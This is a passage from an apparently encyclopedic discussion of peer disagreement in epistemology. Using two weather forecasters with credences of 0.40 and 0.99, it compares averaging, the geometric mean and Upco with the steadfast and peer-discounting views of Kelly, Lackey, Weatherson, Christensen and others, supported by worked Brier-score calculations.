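Since Christensen speaks only of coming close to splitting the difference, Jehle and Fitelson also tried approximate averaging. In one of their examples, any rule that respects conditionalization must miss the exact average by about six percentage points on at least one claim. A gap of that size might be tolerable, but it means the simple formula can't be quite what the equal weight view requires.

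### What the odds rules do with one

The geometric mean handles the satellite picture well, giving 0.73 in either order. Upco gives the same result whatever order you meet people in. Both also distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999, but they count your colleague's extra confidence as if it were fully justified.

Suppose that you and nine other forecasters all say 0.40, and only your colleague says 0.99. Upco puts the chance of rain at 0.63. If your colleague says 0.9999 instead, it rises to 0.994. It would take twelve people at 0.40 to bring the result below one half against a single 0.99, and twenty-three against a single 0.9999. No number of them would be enough against a report of 1. (Linear averaging gives about 0.45 in all these cases if there are ten of you at 0.40.)

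A single report moves the geometric mean less when many people take part, because each person's odds count for less. With ten people at 0.40, the mean is 0.51 if your colleague says 0.99 and 0.62 if they say 0.9999. But a report of 1 still makes the mean 1, so a colleague who carelessly rounds 0.99 up to "certain" would make you certain too.

If one colleague is certain that it will rain and another is certain that it won't, Upco requires dividing 0 by 0, so it gives no answer. The geometric mean gives none either. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge this about Upco, but note that such a clash has probability 0 under the rule's assumptions. They also consider opposing credences that approach 1 and 0 at the same rate. These cancel out, so six people who are virtually certain of rain and five who are virtually certain of a dry day have the same effect as one person who is virtually certain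 of rain.

This works only if they are all equally close to certainty. If one colleague says 0.99 and another says 0.0001, Upco combines the two into a credence of just under 0.01, because the second is about a hundred times as extreme. Few people choose between 0.01 and 0.0001 carefully enough to justify this.

Mulligan diagnoses failures like these in the existing rules, and argues that a Bayesian approach can also account for differences in competence and for opinions that depend on one another. The three formulas, in their basic form, cannot account for either because they take only credences as inputs.

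### The assumption behind Upco

Easwaran and colleagues think the right way to respond to a peer's credence is to conditionalize on it. But that requires prior opinions about everything the peer might say, and you are unlikely to have any if the peer is, say, a professor from Helsinki you have just met. Their shortcut, Upco, gives the same answer as full conditionalization if the peer's reports follow a particular pattern.

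In their illustration, a peer rounds every credence to the nearest tenth, so there are eleven possible reports. If the claim is true, the probability of each report is proportional to the credence reported, rising from 0 for a report of 0 to 1/55 for 0.1, 2/55 for 0.2, and so on up to 10/55 for 1. If the claim is false, the probabilities are reversed, falling from 10/55 for a report of 0 to 0 for a report of 1. A report of 0.9 is then nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, which matches the peer's own odds of nine to one. By the same assumption, your colleague is 99 times as likely to say 0.99 before a wet day as before a dry one. A peer who fits this pattern also never reports 1 for a false claim.

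Easwaran and colleagues show that Upco also works for a cautious peer who nearly always reports something close to 0.5, as long as the ratios stay the same. So Upco can still work if your colleague hardly ever says 0.99, but you do have to believe that when they say it, they are right often enough to justify it.

If a peer is overconfident, this is false. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's quiz, the answers that people gave at odds of about 99 to 1 were right often enough to support odds of only about 4. Upco would still multiply your odds by 99. (Using the true ratio instead means applying Bayes's theorem to the report itself.)

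Easwaran and colleagues provide a correction for optimists, such as a basketball fan who overrates the local team. Normally a report of 0.5 leaves your credence unchanged, but for the fan you might raise this break-even point to 0.6. If you did the same for your colleague, your odds on rain would fall from 66:1 to 44:1, but your credence would fall only from 0.985 to 0.978. The correction suits a forecaster who overestimates the chance of rain, but an overconfident one may favor neither outcome and report 0.01 as rashly as 0.99.

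### When you have both read the same charts

The simple form of Upco also assumes that the two of you have separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. That would be ideal if you had studied only the satellite images and your colleague only the station reports, but you both studied everything.

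Easwaran and colleagues discuss this problem using Christensen's two meteorologists. They apply Upco to the question of how strongly the data support rain, rather than to rain itself, because that is what the two forecasters have judged independently. Suppose there are only two possible readings of the charts, one on which rain is 39% likely and one on which it is certain. You are 98.4% sure of the lower reading and your colleague is 98.4% sure of the higher one, so your credence in rain is 0.40 and your colleague's is 0.99. Because you favor opposite readings equally strongly, Upco makes the readings equally likely, and your credence in rain becomes 0.695.

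So the rule that seemed to require 0.985 now gives the same answer as averaging. For strict peers, this seems the better way to use the rule, and 0.985 seems to come from counting the same charts twice.

It doesn't solve the problem of excessive confidence, though, because your colleague may also be surer than you about how to read the data. If you are 75% sure of your reading and your colleague is 99% sure of the other one, Upco makes your colleague's reading 33 times as likely as yours. Easwaran et al. describe a case in which one meteorologist is certain of a reading and a less certain one defers completely. They stipulate that the certain meteorologist is a perfect judge of the evidence, but the formula would give the same result if that person were a terrible judge.

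### Equal weight without averaging

Defenders of the equal weight view can reply that their view never required averaging. Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, describes a doctor who works out the dose of a drug for a patient. The doctor feels very sure of the answer but settles on a credence of 0.97 because anyone can make a mistake in a calculation. An equally qualified colleague, working independently and also allowing for mistakes, reaches a credence of 0.96 in the same dose. The colleague's result confirms the answer, so the doctor should become more confident, but splitting the difference would lower the doctor's credence to 0.965.

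Upco gets this right. It multiplies the odds, about 32 and 24, to get nearly 770, which is a credence of about 0.999. The dose would be wrong only if both doctors had gone wrong, which is very unlikely. The geometric mean does no better than averaging here, since it can never go beyond the more extreme of the two opinions. In a later paper, Christensen makes the same point with credences of 0.92 and 0.91. He concludes that neither conciliation in general nor equal weight in particular always requires you to split the difference.

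Easwaran and colleagues take the essence of the equal weight view to be that the result depends only on the credences, not on who holds which. You would have to end up in the same place if you had said 0.99 and your colleague had said 0.40. All three rules meet this condition, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the faults of averaging refute the view. But equal weight in this sense is then compatible with 0.695, 0.89 and 0.985, so it doesn't determine which of them to put in the forecast.

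In the drug-dose case, it makes sense to multiply the doctors' odds because both had already lowered their confidence to allow for their own mistakes. You don't know whether your colleague has done this. If they had said 0.01 instead of 0.99, Upco would give a chance of rain of about 0.007, which would be reasonable only if their figure already allowed for error and rested on separate evidence.

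## The case for keeping your own view

The usual rules for combining credences don't take the charts into account. If you say 0.40 and your colleague says 0.99, the rules give the same forecast whether a storm is already over the next county or the pressure has been high all week. Defenders of steadfastness think this can't be right. Few of them believe you may simply ignore a peer, but they hold that you can sometimes stay at or near your own figure, though they disagree about why.

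### When the peer has misread the evidence

Kelly imagines two people who have the same evidence about a hypothesis. One gives it a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.8, so on the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. If the evidence in fact supports 0.2, then the first person judged it correctly and the second badly overestimated the case for the hypothesis. Kelly finds it implausible that both should change their credences by the same amount when only the second had misjudged the evidence.

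Kelly argues that what you should believe depends on your total evidence. Once the two forecasters have compared notes, their evidence consists of the original evidence and the fact that one of them responded to it with 0.2 and the other with 0.8. On the equal weight view, the two opinions alone determine what they should now believe. But a forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain only because it tends to go with rain, just as red litmus paper tends to go with acid. Kelly sees no reason to count the two opinions and ignore all the other indicators.

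Even the person who judged correctly has to move a little toward the peer's view. Suppose you prove a mathematical conjecture and your proof is sound, but a colleague you respect studies it carefully and calls it unsound. Three more colleagues, each working alone, reach the same verdict, and eventually the whole profession agrees with them. You should no longer be practically certain that the proof is sound. But if you could give the first colleague's verdict no weight, you could do the same with each later one, and you would remain as confident as when you started.

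Kelly has no formula for the size of the move. In the 0.2 and 0.8 case, the two opinions pull about equally hard in opposite directions, but they dilute the original evidence, so the answer should lie somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. As more peers report, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, provided they reached those opinions separately. (This is softer than the view in Kelly's 2005 paper.)

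On Kelly's view, how you and your colleague should revise your forecasts depends on what the charts support. If they support 0.40, you should go up somewhat but stop short of 0.695, and your colleague should come down most of the way. If they support 0.97, you should make the large correction. The view also easily explains why you can dismiss an absurd report. If a friend says that your share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, the bill is stronger evidence than your friend's good record at arithmetic.

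Christensen agrees that an outsider who had the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5, because one opinion supports the correct reading and the other opposes it. But the person who said 0.2 isn't an outsider, and they can't use their own opinion to check itself. If you add up a bill and get $43, you become surer if a friend gets $43 too, but not by reflecting on your own answer. So the person at 0.2 has only one new thing to take into account, the peer's 0.8, and nothing to balance it.

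Christensen also argues that evenly balanced information can give you reason to stop leaning towards one answer. A museum visitor sees a painting that looks red, then reads on a sign that half the canvases are red and half are white but lit to look red. The sign supports neither answer over the other, but the visitor should no longer think the painting is more likely to be red than white. Whether a peer's 0.99 undermines your own assessment as thoroughly depends on how likely you thought you were to be the one in error if such a gap appeared.

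### Is rational belief too easy to reach?

Kelly's other objection concerns two people who are both wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one has 0.7 and the other 0.9. On the equal weight view, just meeting and splitting the difference makes 0.8 reasonable for both. Similarly, if the charts support 0.40, two overconfident forecasters at 0.95 and 0.99 could make 0.97 reasonable by averaging.

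The problem is worse when only one person is involved. If the opinions of everyone involved settle what is reasonable, then the opinion of someone working alone should settle it too. A lone forecaster who arrived at a probability of 0.99 would be reasonable to hold it, and nobody could be overconfident before learning someone else's opinion.

Tal, in *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, sorts the replies into three groups and rejects them all. The simplest is that only people who began with a rational credence have to conciliate, so the two overconfident forecasters gain nothing by meeting. Tal compares this to requiring bicycle helmets only for riders who won't have an accident. Conciliating was meant to protect you when you are the one who has made a mistake, but this restriction would require it only when you haven't. The rule is also hard to follow knowingly. If you believe you have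 followed it correctly, you must believe that your original credence was rational. When only one of you can be rational, you must then believe that your colleague's wasn't, and you no longer have a reason to change your credence.

Other conciliationists say that conciliating is necessary for a rational credence but not sufficient. Christensen argues that it is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't be expected to repair every earlier mistake. Tal replies with a case in which the person notices the mistake. Suppose your colleague hears your 0.40, rechecks the charts, finds an error, and correctly concludes that everything now known supports 0.40. Your colleague has moved all the way from 0.99 to 0.40 instead of partway, and it's hard to see what they did wrong.

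The remaining reply is that you should conciliate from the credence the evidence supported, whatever you thought. This is close to Kelly's position, and it avoids the problem of bad opinions becoming good ones when the peers who hold them meet. The familiar difficulty is that if you are sure you identified what the charts support, you have no reason to move away from it. If you aren't sure, you are left with a credence you suspect is irrational, which conciliation was supposed to prevent. Christensen has argued that this suspicion is harmless unless it suggests that some other credence would be more accurate. Tal answers that a credence you ought to hold for the sake of accuracy is the rational one, so you can't coherently think it irrational.

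Meeting a peer halfway therefore doesn't guarantee that you are being rational, and conciliationists shouldn't claim that it does. But the helmet comparison also supports their view. Riders wear helmets because they can't tell in advance who will crash, and you likewise can't tell whether you or your colleague misread the charts.

### What you know about yourself

In a case called "Elementary Math", a colleague you have always trusted with simple sums denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Jennifer Lackey thinks you needn't become less confident. You know that you are sober, sincere and paying attention, but you can't be nearly as sure that your colleague is, so the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with them.

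Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance* that the force of a disagreement depends mainly on how much justified confidence you have in your belief and on what you know about your own situation. In *What should we do when we disagree?*, Lackey (2010) presents this view as a way to avoid two problems. If you may always stand firm, it is hard to explain why many independent dissenters should eventually sway you. If you must always conciliate, a single dissenter gets too much weight when many other peers agree with you.

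Personal knowledge matters a lot in a dispute about 2 + 2 and very little in a dispute about a restaurant bill. Christensen's explanation is that most disagreements over mental arithmetic come from ordinary slips, which you don't notice yourself making. Knowing that you are sober and sincere rules out only the strange explanations, which were unlikely anyway. Nobody makes an ordinary slip with 2 + 2, so only the strange explanations are left, and you can rule out most of them in your own case.

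Suppose a sober person gets 2 + 2 wrong one time in a million, and a colleague is joking, drunk or otherwise not really answering one time in a thousand. If exactly one of you is wrong, the chance that it's your colleague is about 99.9%. If each of you instead badly misreads the charts one day in fifty, and the chance that your colleague isn't really answering stays at one in a thousand, that figure falls to about 51%. To be 90% sure that the fault is your colleague's, you would have to think it about eight times as likely that your colleague isn't really answering as that you have misread the charts.

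Your colleague's 0.99 isn't nearly that strange. They aren't joking or ill, and forecasters misread complicated charts much more often than they use charts from the wrong day. But suppose a large area of high pressure was sitting over the region, all ten model runs were dry, and you had said 0.02. Forecasters almost never differ much on such a day, so if your colleague said 0.99, you would reasonably ask whether they had opened last week's file. Their answer would be strange because the question is so easy that two careful people should hardly ever be that far apart. If you had said 0.90, you wouldn't have given their 0.99 a second thought.

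### Your own judgement as a starting point

David Enoch argued in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that you can't stand back and treat your own judgement and a peer's alike, as you could with two equally reliable thermometers that disagree. When you think about tomorrow's weather, you weigh the charts, as you understand them, against your colleague's opinion, rather than weighing the fact that you believe 0.40 against the fact that your colleague believes 0.99.

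As Justin explains the argument, Enoch infers that you may count the disagreement against your colleague's record more heavily than against your own. Enoch admits that this begs the question in a way, but thinks this is harmless because all deliberation has to start from the beliefs and methods you already have. He still concludes that you should become less confident of the disputed claim and lower your estimate of both your reliability and your colleague's, but lower your colleague's further.

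Justin objects that Enoch uses the disagreement twice. You should lower your confidence if the disagreement shows that you may be mistaken, or your opinion of your colleague if it shows that they are mistaken. Justin argues that once you have blamed your colleague, you have already accounted for the disagreement.

This objection doesn't seem decisive, because you can split the expected error between yourself and your colleague. Suppose you have each been right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts. You now disagree about another, so exactly one of you is wrong, and you are 70% confident that it's your colleague. Your expected score becomes 90.7 out of 101 and your colleague's 90.3. Your success rate falls from 90% to about 89.8% and your colleague's to about 89.4%, without counting anything twice. But this calculation doesn't justify the 70%. You need some initial level of confidence, but that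 is no reason to start at 70% rather than 50%, and your colleague can just as well start from their own beliefs.

This argument suits an overconfident peer almost too well. A peer at 0.99 who starts from their own reading of the charts is already almost certain of rain, so your 0.40 looks to them like a mistake, while you start with the question still open. If you both reason as Enoch suggests, your peer will probably revise their view less than you will.

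### Must you set your own reasoning aside?

All three arguments challenge Independence, the rule against dismissing a peer by relying on your own reasoning about the disputed claim. Kelly's view conflicts with it directly, since it lets the person who read the evidence correctly use that reading to judge the peer. Lackey and the philosopher Ernest Sosa think that cases like 2 + 2 refute it. In such cases, you suspect that something is wrong with your colleague only because their answer conflicts with one you are so sure of.

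Christensen disagrees, because you can reason, as you did about the carefully checked restaurant bill, that something strange has happened and that you can vouch only for yourself. This reasoning doesn't rely on the answer being 4, so you reach Lackey's verdict without breaking the rule.

Kelly has a case in which following Independence seems strange. In Justin's adaptation, a magazine editor who is usually reliable on history announces that the Black Death never happened. Most people would reason that it did happen, so the editor is wrong. Independence forbids this reasoning, although you may still reason that the editor is probably joking or has lost a bet. Kelly thinks nobody needs to reason so indirectly. Errol Lord makes the related complaint that Independence shouldn't prohibit good reasoning, even if it allows other reasoning that leads to the right answer.

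Another example, from a 2018 paper by Moon, poses a bigger problem for the wording of Independence. A reliable source tells you that David is at a party and that Peter is unreliable about David's whereabouts. You later meet Peter, who says that David stayed at home. You would naturally ignore him. But you learned both facts from the same statement, and you used that statement to conclude that David was at the party, so Independence seems to stop you from using it against Peter.

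Under Justin's narrower principle, you set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question, so you can ignore Peter. You can also answer the editor with evidence beyond common historical knowledge, such as a magazine article on the plague that you have just read. Justin concedes that this gets harder if the editor has read the same article.

You and your colleague are in that position with the whole afternoon's data. You have no extra article, and nobody has told you that your colleague is unreliable about rain. These examples give you a good reason to reword Independence, or even to drop it for facts as well established as the Black Death, but they don't show that you may reject 0.99 because your own reading of difficult charts came out at 0.40.

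### Who gets to stand firm?

Kelly's argument gives more weight to the view of whoever judged correctly, but Kelly admits that it may be hard to tell who that was. A colleague's defence of their opinion may seem weak because it is weak, or because you are too attached to your own view to see the defence's merits, and the two cases can feel exactly the same.

You can measure the effect of keeping your own view with expected Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose that on a long series of days you put the chance of rain at 0.40 and your colleague puts it at 0.99. On half of those days the charts support 0.40 and it rains 40% of the time, and on the other half they support 0.99 and it rains 99% of the time. Someone who always knew which reading was right would score about 0.12. If you meet halfway every time, you score 0.21. If you stay at 0.40 every time because your reading seems right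 to you, you score 0.30, and so does your colleague by staying at 0.99. Kelly has described what an excellent judge would do, but if two people each assume they are that judge, they do worse than if they had compromised.

Kelly replies that people who reason well have some ability to tell that they have, and that good reasoning still differs from bad even when both feel convincing. If you recognise and follow the better reading even 80% of the time, you will score about 0.19 on those same days, which is better than meeting halfway. Kelly can also answer Elga's argument about the horse races. Elga showed that it would be absurd to be 70% sure of your own side in *every* disagreement, but on Kelly's view there is no fixed figure, and in some disagreements you should think the mistake was more likely yours.

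That reply still relies on a skill that the disagreement gives you reason to doubt. Conciliationists can allow you to recheck the charts with your colleague for the mistake, but they won't let you skip that check just because you already feel sure.

*Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement* (Vavova, 2013) argues against the idea underlying Lackey's view, that the more rationally confident you are, the less you need to revise. Two of its examples count against this idea, even though Lackey's view may seem to offer something easier to check, since you usually know how confident you are. In the first, you are bad at percentages and so afraid of undertipping that you get worse. You calculate, without much confidence, that each share of a bill is $43, and your friend says $385. You should keep what little confidence you had, even if your friend is a mathematical genius, because your friend is far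 more likely to be joking than the share is to be $385. In the second, you and your friend are both superb at this, and you get $43 while your friend gets $44. You were rightly very confident, but you still have to give up a lot of that confidence.

Vavova thinks it matters more how clear the evidence was and how much disagreement you expected. If you draw a black marble from an urn that you thought held only white ones, you learn a great deal about the urn. If you thought it was half black, you learn very little. A forecaster who found the charts clear enough for 0.99 should have expected a good colleague to say something similar, so your 0.40 ought to come as a shock. You found the charts murky and expected a range of opinions, and had your colleague said 0.55 you would hardly have needed to move. On this reasoning, the person who was nearly certain usually has more to learn from the disagreement.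 (You can't quite relax, because you didn't expect anyone to say 0.99 either.)

An exemption from revision for confident people would favor your colleague, who is at 0.99, rather than you. You could hardly claim it, since 0.40 is barely a conviction, and on Lackey's account weakly held beliefs need the most revision.

Lackey can answer that the exemption covers only *justified* confidence, so an overconfident peer doesn't qualify. This is true, but overconfident people generally think their confidence is justified, and your colleague can truthfully add that they are sober and paying attention. Lackey therefore faces the same problem as Kelly, which is how to tell good judgement from bad while you are exercising it.

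You might also reply that 0.40 can be a very firm opinion. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads isn't high, but it would be foolish to give it up because somebody else felt sure of heads. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, uses "net resilience" to separate cases that call for a large concession from cases that don't. Resilience is roughly how well a credence stands up to new evidence. It is a better test than confidence for the coin, because everyone knows how the odds arise. With the charts, though, you and your colleague disagree partly about how firm your 0.40 should be.

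In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong adds that Lackey's view can make people too stubborn about ordinary evidence. In one example, Keith sees a man steal a library book, identifies him as his student Tom Grabit, and calls out the name, and the thief runs off. Keith's colleague Terence says it can't have been Tom, who has an identical twin and had told Terence he would be at a conference thousands of miles away. Because Keith was rightly very confident and knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, Lackey's conditions, read strictly, let him conclude that something is wrong with Terence and ignore the twin. Besong thinks a weaker version, associated with Michael Bergmann, is more promising. It lets you stand firm only when the most reasonable explanation of the disagreement is that the other person is mistaken, but its defenders haven't said what makes that explanation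 the most reasonable.

### Where standing firm works and where it fails

Steadfastness works best when your colleague's report isn't based on good evidence. If they say 0.99 for an irrelevant reason, or say it routinely, you keep a sensible forecast that averaging would have made worse. A more extreme report also doesn't move you. If your colleague goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, or to complete certainty, you stay at 0.40, whereas the odds rules would have moved you nearly all the way to their forecast.

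It does badly when a peer exaggerates but is usually right about the direction. Take only the days on which you say 0.40 and your colleague says 0.99. Here are the expected Brier scores for three policies, depending on how often it rains on such days:

| Share of these days with rain | Stay at 0.40 | Meet at 0.695 | Adopt 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
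| 80% | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If it rains on 80% of these days, your colleague is badly overconfident, since their forecasts fail twenty times as often as they should. But you would still do better to copy their 0.99 than to stay at 0.40. Moving halfway to their forecast is better than staying at 0.40 if it rains on more than about 55% of such days.

Kelly's view can avoid this mistake, because your colleague's record on such days is part of your total evidence, along with the charts. If you know that it usually rains when they are this sure, you should forecast rain. But then you are no longer keeping your own view, and your forecast depends mostly on your colleague's record.

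## Giving the peer less weight, and whether that splits the difference

If settling on 0.40 gives your colleague's opinion too little weight, and settling on 0.695 gives too much weight to someone who is far too sure, the obvious response is to count their opinion for less than your own, which might put you at 0.50 or 0.55. You then have to explain why their opinion deserves less weight than yours, and why that much less.

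### Why being too sure is a reason for less trust

If the office archive again shows that confidence above 0.85 is unreasonable when the models disagree this much, then your colleague who says 0.99 has made some mistake about tomorrow. Someone who has made one mistake on a question is more likely to have made another, because haste or a pet theory can cause errors at several steps. So you should trust them less about tomorrow's rain than you did this morning, though you may still trust them about everything else.

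Supporters of equal weight can accept this, because the ceiling comes from the archive rather than your own reading of today's charts. Kelly notes that they can also discount a peer who was visibly distracted while surveying the evidence or had taken a mind-numbing drug.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, discusses a much clearer sign of error. You and a friend each add up the same whole numbers. You get 50 and your friend gets 400*e*, which can't be right because *e* (2.718…) is irrational. You could have predicted before doing the sum that anyone who gave such an answer would be wrong, so you can give it no weight. Saying 0.99 when the ceiling is 0.85 is a far milder error, and it seems to call for a smaller reduction in weight.

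Equally competent people don't always deserve equal weight either. Weatherson imagines two people who are equally bad at judging a question and whose evidence is irrelevant to it. One declines to form an opinion, and the other becomes sure. If the first starts at 0.5 and the second says 0.99, averaging takes the first to 0.745, although the only support for the claim is an incompetent judge's opinion. Peers are only as good as each other, and both may be hopeless. You and your colleague aren't hopeless, but when you are judging a day that nobody can predict, you are closer to these two than to a pair of diners checking a bill.

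How much to discount your colleague's forecast depends partly on what they got wrong. If they misread the charts, you should doubt even the direction of their forecast. If they read the charts well but forgot to allow for error, rain is still more likely than you thought, but less likely than they said. It would then make more sense to lower their 0.99 to 0.85 and average that equally with your own forecast, which gives 0.625.

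You also need to be sure that your colleague is *too* confident and not just more confident than you. If the archive showed that good forecasters nearly always give probabilities above 0.90 or below 0.10 on days like this, your own 0.40 would be the suspicious figure, and your colleague could give your forecast less weight for being too timid.

### Is someone you discount still a peer?

You can stop regarding someone as a peer, or *demote* them, as philosophers say, without ignoring them. Their opinion then gets less weight than yours, but that weight need not be anywhere near zero. For example, you don't think of a trainee in their first month as your equal, but if the trainee expects rain, you should still become slightly more confident that it will rain.

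Comesaña's *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) describes the conciliatory approach in a way that allows for giving the peer less weight. On that approach, you move toward another person's view in proportion to how much you trust them. You meet them halfway if you thought beforehand that the two of you would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement. On the nonconciliatory approach, your response needn't match your earlier degree of trust.

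So a colleague whose opinion you rightly discount is no longer fully your peer, at least about tomorrow's rain. They are still a likelihood peer, because their record is as good as yours, but they stop being a conditional peer when they say 0.99 on such a day. They may well be a conditional peer again tomorrow afternoon, when they say 0.70.

Demoting someone just because you keep disagreeing is more controversial. Elga's argument about the horse races seems to rule it out, and Kelly thinks this makes demotion too hard. In Kelly's example, you meet someone at the first session of a seminar, find them sensible, and take them for a peer. Over the term you disagree often, and their arguments strike you as flimsy. Kelly thinks you can reasonably demote them by the end, provided the arguments really are flimsy and you aren't just too dogmatic to see their merits. It helps that you took them for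 a peer after a single meeting. Your colleague's standing rests on years of forecasts, so one wild figure should damage it much less.

Kelly also objects that Elga's position makes the order of discovery matter. Elga allows you to deny that a friend is your peer about abortion if you also disagree about many related moral questions. If you learn of these disagreements first, and only later find that you agree about much else in ethics, you never regarded your friend as a peer, so you may keep your views. If you learn of the agreements first, you accept your friend as a peer and can't use the disagreements to withdraw that status, so you must suspend judgement. Yet you end up with the same information either way. Anyone who discounts a colleague should avoid this problem by considering the good record and the strange forecast together, whichever they heard of first.

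A peer can even give you reason to demote him by doubting that he is your peer. Gausselin's *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* develops an example of Mulligan's in which Tom is 0.9 confident that Jimmy is his peer, but Jimmy, who thinks Tom is cleverer, is only 0.1 confident of this. If Tom splits the difference, he falls to 0.5 and no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer. But he gave Jimmy's opinion equal weight only because he believed that Jimmy was his peer. If they have also disagreed about some philosophical theory, Tom seems to have reason both to suspend judgement about it, because Jimmy is a peer, and to return to his old view, because Jimmy isn't.

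A colleague who says 0.99 and then admits to always overstating their confidence puts you in a similar position. Gausselin thinks the problem affects every version of conciliation. But it looks less severe if trust comes in degrees, because you can treat the admission as a reason to trust your colleague somewhat less without first deciding whether they are a peer.

### The arithmetic of a discount

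The simplest way to discount a peer is to move a smaller fraction of the way toward them:

New credence = your credence + *w* × (peer's credence − your credence)

You are steadfast if *w* is 0, give equal weight if *w* is 1/2, and adopt the peer's figure if *w* is 1. With *w* = 1/4, your forecast becomes 0.40 + 1/4 × 0.59 = 0.5475, midway between the steadfast 0.40 and the equal-weight 0.695.

For any *w* between 0 and 1/2, you can get the discounted figure by mixing the other two, with a share of 2*w* for equal weight and the rest for steadfastness. If *w* is 0.1, for example, the mixture is one part equal weight to four parts steadfastness, and you forecast 0.459. The choice of *w* matters because you switch from expecting a dry day to expecting a wet one when *w* passes about 0.17.

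Upco multiplies your odds by the peer's, so you can also discount the peer's opinion by raising their odds to a power below 1. Your own odds stay as they are, since your opinion isn't new evidence for itself. Easwaran and colleagues suggest fractional powers for peers who aren't fully independent of one another. If five such peers count as only three independent ones, you raise each peer's odds to the power 3/5.

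If you use a power of 1/2 for your colleague, the odds of 99 shrink to about 9.95. Multiplied by your own odds of 0.67, this gives 6.6, or a credence of 0.87. You have supposedly halved your colleague's influence, but you are still nearly sure of rain. Here is what happens with other reports:

| Your colleague's report | Linear, *w* = 1/4 | Upco, power of 1/2 | Upco, power of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
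| 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.5475 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.9999 | 0.55 | 0.985 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

A colleague can cancel the power of 1/2 by reporting 0.9999 instead of 0.99, since a discounted 0.9999 moves you as far as an undiscounted 0.99. If they report a credence of exactly 1, no power above zero reduces its effect. You would need a power of about 0.13 to lower the result for 0.99 to 0.5475.

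The two methods suit different kinds of distrust. Using a power of 1/2 corrects the figure, since it is like fully trusting a colleague who had said 0.91 instead of 0.99. (Easwaran and colleagues worry about the reverse effect. If you give a power of 2 to a peer who says 0.8, you in effect decide that their evidence deserves 0.94, which is more than they think it does.) Using *w* = 1/4 is like giving equal weight to a colleague who had said 0.695. That is a drastic correction for someone who read the charts well and only exaggerated, but it may be about right for someone who probably misread them.

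### Does a partial discount split the difference?

Since 0.5475 is midway between the two forecasts, you might think it splits the difference between conciliation and steadfastness. Philosophers don't seem to have argued this about an overconfident peer in particular. The closest thing is an objection about peers in general, which Weatherson considers and rejects. Applied to your colleague, it would be that there are good reasons both to go to 0.695 and to stay at 0.40, so you should settle in between.

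Giving the peer less weight might split the difference only in a numerical sense. If one shop sells a kettle for £20 and another for £40, a price of £27 is a mixture of the two, but that doesn't explain why a third shop charges £27. You can describe every *w* between 0 and 1/2 as a mixture, so the description doesn't help you choose one.

It also matters which form of conciliation you have in mind. The midpoint between 0.40 and Upco's 0.985 is about 0.69, almost exactly what you get by averaging with no discount. Someone who told you to split the difference between the two views could therefore mean either 0.55 or 0.69.

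You might instead want a practical compromise. Suppose the office needs one policy for all the days on which you say 0.40 and your colleague says 0.99, and the staff can't agree whether you should stay at 0.40 or move halfway, to 0.695. Whether or not it rains, a compromise at 0.5475 has a better expected Brier score, by about 0.02, than tossing a coin each day to choose between the two policies. The compromise is never the worst of the three forecasts, and it is the best if it rains on between about 47% and 62% of such days.

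Giving the peer less weight is a sensible hedge, but it satisfies neither side. Defenders of equal weight think you have no independent reason to favour yourself. If you give your peer a weight of *w* = 1/4 in yes-or-no disagreements, you in effect treat yourself as three times as likely to be right, so Elga's complaint about becoming the better judge just by disagreeing applies again.

Kelly wouldn't be satisfied either, because a fixed *w* doesn't depend on what the charts support. Weatherson adds that examples like the restaurant bill make it plausible to meet a peer halfway, but nobody has a similar intuition about moving a quarter of the way.

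Another way to combine the views is to use each in different cases. *The coherence of conciliationism* recommends conciliation in weak disagreements and steadfastness in strong ones. If a gap of 59 points counts as strong, you would stay at 0.40 without any discounting. This spares you from choosing an arbitrary number, but you have to say where strong disagreements begin.

### Not knowing which view is right

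The argument is more interesting if you are unsure which theory of disagreement is correct, because you can then get the missing number from your uncertainty. In Weatherson's example, two baseball fans, Apollo and Telemachus, have heard the same rumours about whether an injured player will appear. Apollo's credence that he will is 0.7 and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo has just become convinced of the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. He then learns that Telemachus and another friend, both of whom he considers philosophical peers, think that whoever has the rational credence should keep it. Apollo's confidence in the equal weight view is now only 0.5.

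Weatherson compares this to having two experts on evidence, one of whom says the right credence is 0.5 while the other says it's 0.7. If you trust them equally, your credence should presumably be 0.6. That is a quarter of the way from Apollo's original credence to Telemachus's, so *w* = 1/4.

In general, your *w* would be half your credence in the equal weight view. If you think that view and steadfastness are equally likely to be right about your colleague, you should forecast 0.5475. If you are 80% sure of the equal weight view, *w* is 0.4 and you should forecast 0.636.

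Weatherson rejects this way of rescuing the equal weight view because it gives you no point at which to stop splitting the difference. You and your opponents disagree about whether the view is true, so you split the difference and give it a credence of 0.5. They reject the principle behind that compromise and still give the view no credence. If you split the difference with them again, your credence goes to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on toward 0. Your forecast would meanwhile go from 0.5475 to 0.474, then to 0.437, and eventually back to 0.40, the forecast you would have kept if you had been steadfast.

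*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) discusses a blog post in which Matt Weiner reaches a different stopping point. In Christensen's example, Connie is 0.99 confident of conciliation, and her equally able friend Steadman is 0.99 confident of steadfastness. Connie splits the difference and drops to about 0.5. But she now takes seriously that steadfastness may be right, in which case she should have stayed at 0.99. Mixing the two recommendations gives her about 0.75. She is now fairly confident of conciliation again, so she decides she should have conciliated more and drops to about 0.62.

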